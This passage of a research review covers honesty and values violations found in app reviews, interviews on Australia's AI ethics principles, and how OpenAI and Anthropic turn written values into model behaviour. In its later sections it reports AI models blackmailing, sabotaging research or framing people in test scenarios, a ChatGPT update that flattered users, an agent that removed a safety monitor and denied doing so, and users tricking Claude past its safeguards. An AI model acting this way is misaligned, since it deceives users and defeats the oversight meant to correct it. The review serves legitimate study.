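The researchers identified seven causes of honesty violations. The most common was the desire for more revenue, which 31 participants mentioned. The others were poor design (12), false claims by users or competitors (7), market competition (6), poor testing (6), vague checks by app stores (1) and a badly defined target audience. One developer had heard of colleagues who put more research into tricking people out of their money than into improving the product.

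The study also lists eight remedies. To prevent violations, developers recommended better testing (20 participants), openness with users (16), better design (7), better development practices (6) and personal moral standards (5). After a complaint, they would investigate and fix the problem (30), release a quick fix (17) or use tools to resolve it (2). Some would again be open with users about the problem.

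The remedies poorly match the main cause. Testing catches mistakes, but a hidden fee that a company added to make money can pass the tests because it works as intended. One participant admitted that "sometimes it's not possible to fix it due to business policies". Asked who was responsible for honesty violations, participants chose product owners most often, narrowly ahead of developers. This makes Hussain and colleagues' earlier proposal that product owners could speak up for values in a team look less promising.

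Some reviews contain false claims. One developer's gay dating app received a burst of reviews in a single day calling it a scam, apparently from a group hostile to gay people. A detector would label these as honesty violations, and it might even be scored as correct under the definition based on users' perceptions. Nobody in the study estimated how common such reviews are.

About 77% of the participants agreed that accurate automatic detection of honesty violations would be useful. None had tried the group's models, and the question assumed high accuracy, so this is weak support for the claim that the models have "promising benefits in practice".

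### Independent counts and newer detectors

Researchers outside the group have reached very different figures. Tjikhoeri and colleagues, at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, studied ethical concerns in reviews of ten popular apps, including Facebook, Uber and Zoom. They started with a framework for assessing the ethics of information technology and added nine concerns they found in the reviews, such as scams, censorship and addictive design. They chose that framework over Schwartz's theory because values such as "humble" and "a world of beauty" often have little to do with software.

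In their first random sample of 50 reviews, one (2%) raised an ethical concern. They then selected reviews with a list that grew to 109 keywords, and in the final sample of 3,101 the share was 61.9%. The higher figure reflects how well the keywords worked, so it can't be used to estimate how common such concerns are. The 2% is closer to what a developer would see in practice, but with a sample of only 50, the true share could be anywhere from nearly zero to about 11%.

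Even 11% is only half the corrected figure of 22% for values violations. Much of the gap probably comes from the definitions. Honesty and privacy were the most common of the plainly ethical values in the first study by Obie and colleagues. Together they accounted for 442 cases, also 2% of the reviews. The two studies covered different apps, so the match may be a coincidence, but it is consistent with most of the 26.5% being frustration with software that doesn't work.

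The Dutch study also found complaints more serious than dull apps and lost notes. Of 108 safety complaints about Uber, 24 described sexual assault. Reviews with ethical concerns had lower ratings than other reviews (1.9 stars against 2.6) and attracted more votes from other users. Keywords were also unreliable in this study. Most reviews of the clothes-trading app Vinted that mentioned addiction came from people who liked it a lot, but the researchers still counted them. Their best detector had an F1 score of 0.94 on the filtered reviews, but they expect it to do worse on unfiltered ones.

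Privacy and security get the most attention in this field too. In *Exploring Ethical Concerns of Mobile Applications from App Reviews*, Sorathiya and Ginde (2026) surveyed 37 studies and found much less work on fairness, accountability and safety. Their search covered seven concerns, which did not include honesty.

Language models can find complaints that keyword searches miss. Sorathiya and Ginde (2024), in *Beyond Keywords*, looked for privacy complaints in 43,647 reviews of mental health apps. Their first model estimates whether each review implies any of a set of statements, such as that users do not know how the app shares their data. It can detect a complaint about an app that sells people's information even if the word "privacy" never appears, and exclude a review that mentions a "private room" for couples therapy. A second model, a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1, then removes false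 alarms. The method found 1,008 privacy reviews that an earlier keyword search had missed. That search, with a manual check, had found 1,376.

Later work supports this. *EAVIT* (2025) reports that large language models identify human values in text better than earlier methods do, though it concerns text in general. *CMER* (2025) presents another context-aware way to find reviews with ethical concerns. A language model that reads whole reviews would be unlikely to misclassify a tamed parrot as a violation of obedience, but it would still need a definition that separates violations from faults. A prompt in *AI-Based Measurement of Innovation* (2025) shows one simple way to do this. It has a model sort reviews into nine categories, including separate ones for bugs, payment, customer support, data and privacy, and ethical concerns, and a review can go in more than one. A complaint about a crash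 would then count as a bug, while one about a hidden parking fee could count as both a payment problem and an ethical concern.

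## What the findings mean for AI systems, 2021 to 2026

Whittle's group mostly studied ordinary software, such as parking apps and a public organisation's internal systems, but two of the papers comment briefly on AI. Obie and colleagues quote one of the 2017 Asilomar principles for AI, which says that designers should make sure the goals and behaviour of highly autonomous AI systems align with human values "throughout their operation". They extend this principle to mobile apps because apps are everywhere and often contain AI models. They also describe mining app reviews as reactive, and think it should come second to agreeing on values with stakeholders before anyone builds the app.

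In their SAFe study, Hussain and colleagues write that Europe's data protection regulation is very long and still imprecise, while governments' frameworks for ethical AI are shorter but "still very high level". Neither specifies what a development team should change in its daily work. The study offers no evidence about AI teams, but Whittle and his colleagues at CSIRO were soon collecting some.

### Interviews about Australia's AI ethics principles

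The Australian government published eight voluntary principles for AI in 2019. Between February and April 2021, CSIRO researchers interviewed 21 of the agency's scientists and engineers about these principles. Whittle co-wrote two articles on the results. *AI Ethics Principles in Practice* (Sanderson, Douglas and colleagues, 2021) discusses them principle by principle, while *Software Engineering for Responsible AI* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) arranges them by stage of development. The dates, job titles and counts match, so the two articles count as one piece of evidence. *Towards Implementing Responsible AI* (2022) appears to use the same interviews.

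Ten interviewees worked in computer science, six in health and biosecurity, and five on land and water. Twelve led teams or groups. Each interviewee received a summary of the principles in advance and picked the three or four that mattered most in their work. The interviewers then asked how each principle had come up, what the person had done about it and what tools would help. The median interview lasted 37 minutes.

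| Principle | Interviews (of 21) | What people did or suggested | What remained difficult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability and safety | 19 | Better training data, designs that fail safely, updates with new data | Assessing systems that change over time |
| Transparency and explainability | 18 | Simpler models, showing the factors behind a prediction | Clients' confidential data and code |
| Privacy and security | 17 | Removing identities, combining records, training on data that stays with its owners | Less accurate models |
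| Accountability | 13 | Logs, tests agreed with clients | Disagreement over who is responsible |
| Human, social and environmental well-being | 11 | Projects with a beneficial aim, such as protecting threatened species | Predicting effects on society |
| Fairness | 10 | Rebalancing or weighting the data | Bias that nobody can fully remove |
| Contestability (people can challenge a result) | 8 | Letting clinicians overrule a recommendation | Results too complex to challenge |
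| Human-centred values | 3 | Designing projects with Indigenous groups | Values that nobody states explicitly |

The principle closest to Whittle's earlier research came up least, but this doesn't show that the 18 people who didn't raise it ignored human values. The principle covers human rights, diversity and autonomy, while several values from Schwartz's list, including privacy and equality, largely fall under other principles. Interviewees had also been asked to choose among the principles, so the low count partly means that they found others more relevant. One interviewee thought the principle applied less to systems that have no direct contact with people. Sanderson and colleagues suggest adapting the methods based on Schwartz's theory to AI, but did not try this.

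As in the SAFe unit, procedures supported privacy. Interviewees mentioned privacy impact assessments, ethics committees and clients who let researchers use data only on the clients' own servers. It also helped when protecting privacy required no sacrifice. One interviewee described splitting genetic data across many machines, which limits what any one machine holds, and said that people did this "Not because it's safer, but because it's more efficient".

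### Trade-offs and gaps

However, the principles often conflicted. Removing personal details from data protects privacy but can make a model less accurate. It can also be hard to determine who is accountable for a failure when the explanation depends on information that a client wants to keep private. A medical team may use data from a single ethnic group because that makes it easier to build a working system, but it is then unclear how well the system works for everyone else. One team accepted slightly lower accuracy in exchange for a model whose predictions it could explain.

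Lu and colleagues say that when two principles conflicted, developers usually followed one and overrode the other, and that the people affected should have had a say. They also note that interviewees said little about how they dealt with trade-offs, so it is hard to know how common this was. Neither the eight principles nor the method used in the Patchworks project has a rule for settling such conflicts.

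Lu and colleagues found other gaps that the SAFe researchers would recognize. Teams tended to assess risk only once, which is a problem for AI because a model can get worse as conditions change from those in its training data. Teams also often left out ethical requirements or stated them only as broad aims. For example, one interviewee felt good about a project to forecast grass yields because it would benefit the environment, but a tester can't check an aim that general.

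Some of the hardest problems arose after the scientists handed over their work. One team built a system that made recommendations using criteria it had agreed with the client, but the client then used different criteria. An interviewee said that users might not respect the cautions attached to a model and that "you've got very little control over that". Interviewees disagreed about developers' responsibility after handover. One thought the creator of a technology was as responsible for its effects as the people who decide how to use it, while another said that whether a system still worked in ten years was not the developers' concern.

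The principles also don't cover which systems people should refuse to build. Two interviewees worried about applications such as facial recognition and technology with both civilian and military uses. One said this had "nothing to do with privacy, fairness, and all those issues". Sanderson and colleagues therefore suggest that organisations write a separate policy on permissible uses of AI.

To make the principles more practical, Lu and colleagues propose a catalogue of reusable solutions, each with its benefits and drawbacks. One is a switch that changes an AI component from making decisions to making suggestions. Others include requirements that a tester can verify, a tamper-proof record for audits, and continuous checks after release. In *Towards a Roadmap on Software Engineering for Responsible AI*, Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2022) add governance by organisations and regulators. They argue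 that most AI researchers concentrate on algorithms, but the problems occur throughout the system. The proposals are sensible, and some copy products already in use, but the interview study did not test whether they make an AI system more ethical.

The evidence is also narrow and old. All the interviewees worked for one research agency, which also employed the researchers, and many were building prototypes for a known client. The interviews took place more than a year before ChatGPT appeared. A team that builds a risk score for hospital patients can at least list the people the score affects, but the developers of a general-purpose model can't, because people may use the same model to write code or to discuss a divorce. The lack of control over later use is therefore probably a bigger problem now than in 2021.

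There is little more recent evidence, but it supports the same conclusion. *An Empirical Study on Decision-Making Aspects in Responsible Software Engineering for AI* (2025), from Gothenburg in Sweden, draws on seven interviews and a survey of 51 practitioners. It finds that teams still fail to build ethical decision-making into AI development, and that the ethical issues are largely the same as in other software.

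### Do written values reach an AI model?

The organisation studies suggest that written values affect a product only when people and procedures apply them in the work. None of those studies included a company that trains AI models, so applying this to today's models is an inference. Readers can check whether it is plausible, because these companies now publish long statements of values for their models and some information about how they use those statements.

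OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 2026, reorganises the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. On its own, such a list could be as empty as the slogans the Swedish engineers complained about. OpenAI seems aware of this, since its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, calls "Be honest" a good value but "not a complete decision procedure".

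According to the March article, any employee can propose a change to the Spec, and people from several departments approve the final text. A "chain of command" determines whether an instruction from OpenAI, a developer or a user takes priority. The Spec also settles some conflicts between values in advance. When honesty conflicts with warmth, for example, the model should be polite but not tell white lies. Short examples show acceptable and unacceptable answers, and OpenAI has published test scenarios that cover as many of the Spec's statements as possible. This is more procedure than the SAFe unit had, especially for testing.

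Better procedures don't guarantee good content. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, a detailed comparison of the old and new versions, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) objects that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases. If that is right, the new examples fall short of OpenAI's aim in March, which was to choose informative examples, often close to the line between acceptable and unacceptable.

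OpenAI also said in March and October that its models did not yet fully reflect the Spec. Part of the gap is deliberate, because the company usually writes the Spec to describe behaviour up to three months ahead. Other parts come from training, which can't cover every situation and can accidentally teach behaviour that contradicts the Spec. A model may also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, and then behave differently in new situations.

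The comparison with ordinary software starts to fail here, because no line of code makes a language model honest. If an app gives an adviser full access to a user's account, a programmer wrote that permission and another can find it. Developers of language models choose training data and rewards, and then have to measure what the model has learned.

In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, show how much the choice of training data matters. They tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime, and it misbehaved in 22% of tests. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in similar situations only reduced the rate to 15%. When the examples also included good ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%.

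Examples in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice worked better still. A small set of these reduced misbehaviour to about 1%, although the model never had to resist temptation itself in them. Claude drafted the answers and then rewrote them to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of the values it wants Claude to have. Without the rewriting, the rate was 19%. This supports the inference, but a model did work that the agile studies would have given to people.

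In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs, and its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The written values affected the model much more directly than a company's handbook can affect its software, because the model was trained on documents about them. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write in *Claude's Constitution* that its content "directly shapes Claude's behavior".

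Kutasov and colleagues warn, however, that a model might memorise the constitution without internalising it, just as an employee can list a company's values and ignore them. Testing can also mislead, because training on situations close to the blackmail test improved the results on that test but did not reduce misbehaviour in separate, broader audits. A company that checked only the original test would have thought the problem was nearly solved.

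### What user complaints miss

Complaints in app reviews can reveal values violations, although the detectors made many mistakes. It seems reasonable to infer that complaints could also reveal violations in AI systems, and there is some evidence for this. In *Fairness Concerns in App Reviews*, first released in January 2024, Rezaei Nasab, Dashti, Shahin and colleagues ran a detector on about 9.5 million reviews of 108 apps that use AI. It labelled roughly 92,000 reviews, or 1%, as complaints about fairness.

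Some of these users had received worse features on one type of device than on another, and others objected to how the app treated content they had posted. People can notice such things by comparing phones or seeing a post disappear. They can't easily notice that a model has scored their loan application lower than a similar one from somebody else, so the most worrying kind of unfairness may be the least likely to appear in a review.

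An update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, shows a more basic problem. OpenAI released the update on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later because it flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. In May, the company explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* that it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery under control. The update did well in trials with users. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks included no specific test for flattery, and the company went ahead.

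User approval was therefore part of the cause. The first detector by Obie and colleagues would not have helped, because it ignores reviews with a positive tone. Someone who wrote that the chatbot finally understood them would have counted as satisfied. Complaints helped eventually, when users posted absurd examples online, but the update was already public. OpenAI's October 2026 Spec addresses a related problem. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that users can ask the model to take a particular perspective, but it should not assume they want one merely because they seem likely to enjoy hearing it.

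Complaints also depend on people knowing what a system did. In *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, Constantin (2026) mentions an OpenAI agent that removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. A user who believed the denial would have had no reason to complain. Other people are affected by systems they never chose to use. Obie and colleagues give the example of Robodebt, an automated Australian system that sent inaccurate debt notices to people on welfare, who could not review it in an app store.

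Developers can avoid some of these problems by examining conversations directly. For *Values in the Wild*, published in April 2025, Huang, Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic took 700,000 conversations with Claude from one week and kept about 308,000 that involved more than plain facts. They used a Claude model to identify the values expressed in each one, and found 3,307 values in Claude's answers. Helpfulness and professionalism were the most common. Claude strongly supported the user's own values in about 28% of the conversations and strongly resisted them in 3%. In a few conversations, Claude expressed values Anthropic did not want, such as dominance. The researchers thought users had probably tricked the model into ignoring its safeguards.

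This method doesn't depend on anyone being unhappy, so it can find problems that users enjoy. It also builds its list of values from the conversations instead of fitting them into Schwartz's 58 items. But it records the values an answer expresses, which may not match how the model behaves when it acts on its own, and only a company with access to private conversations can use it at this scale. Somebody also still has to judge the answers, because a flattering one could easily count as emotional support, and the 28% doesn't measure how often Claude should have disagreed.
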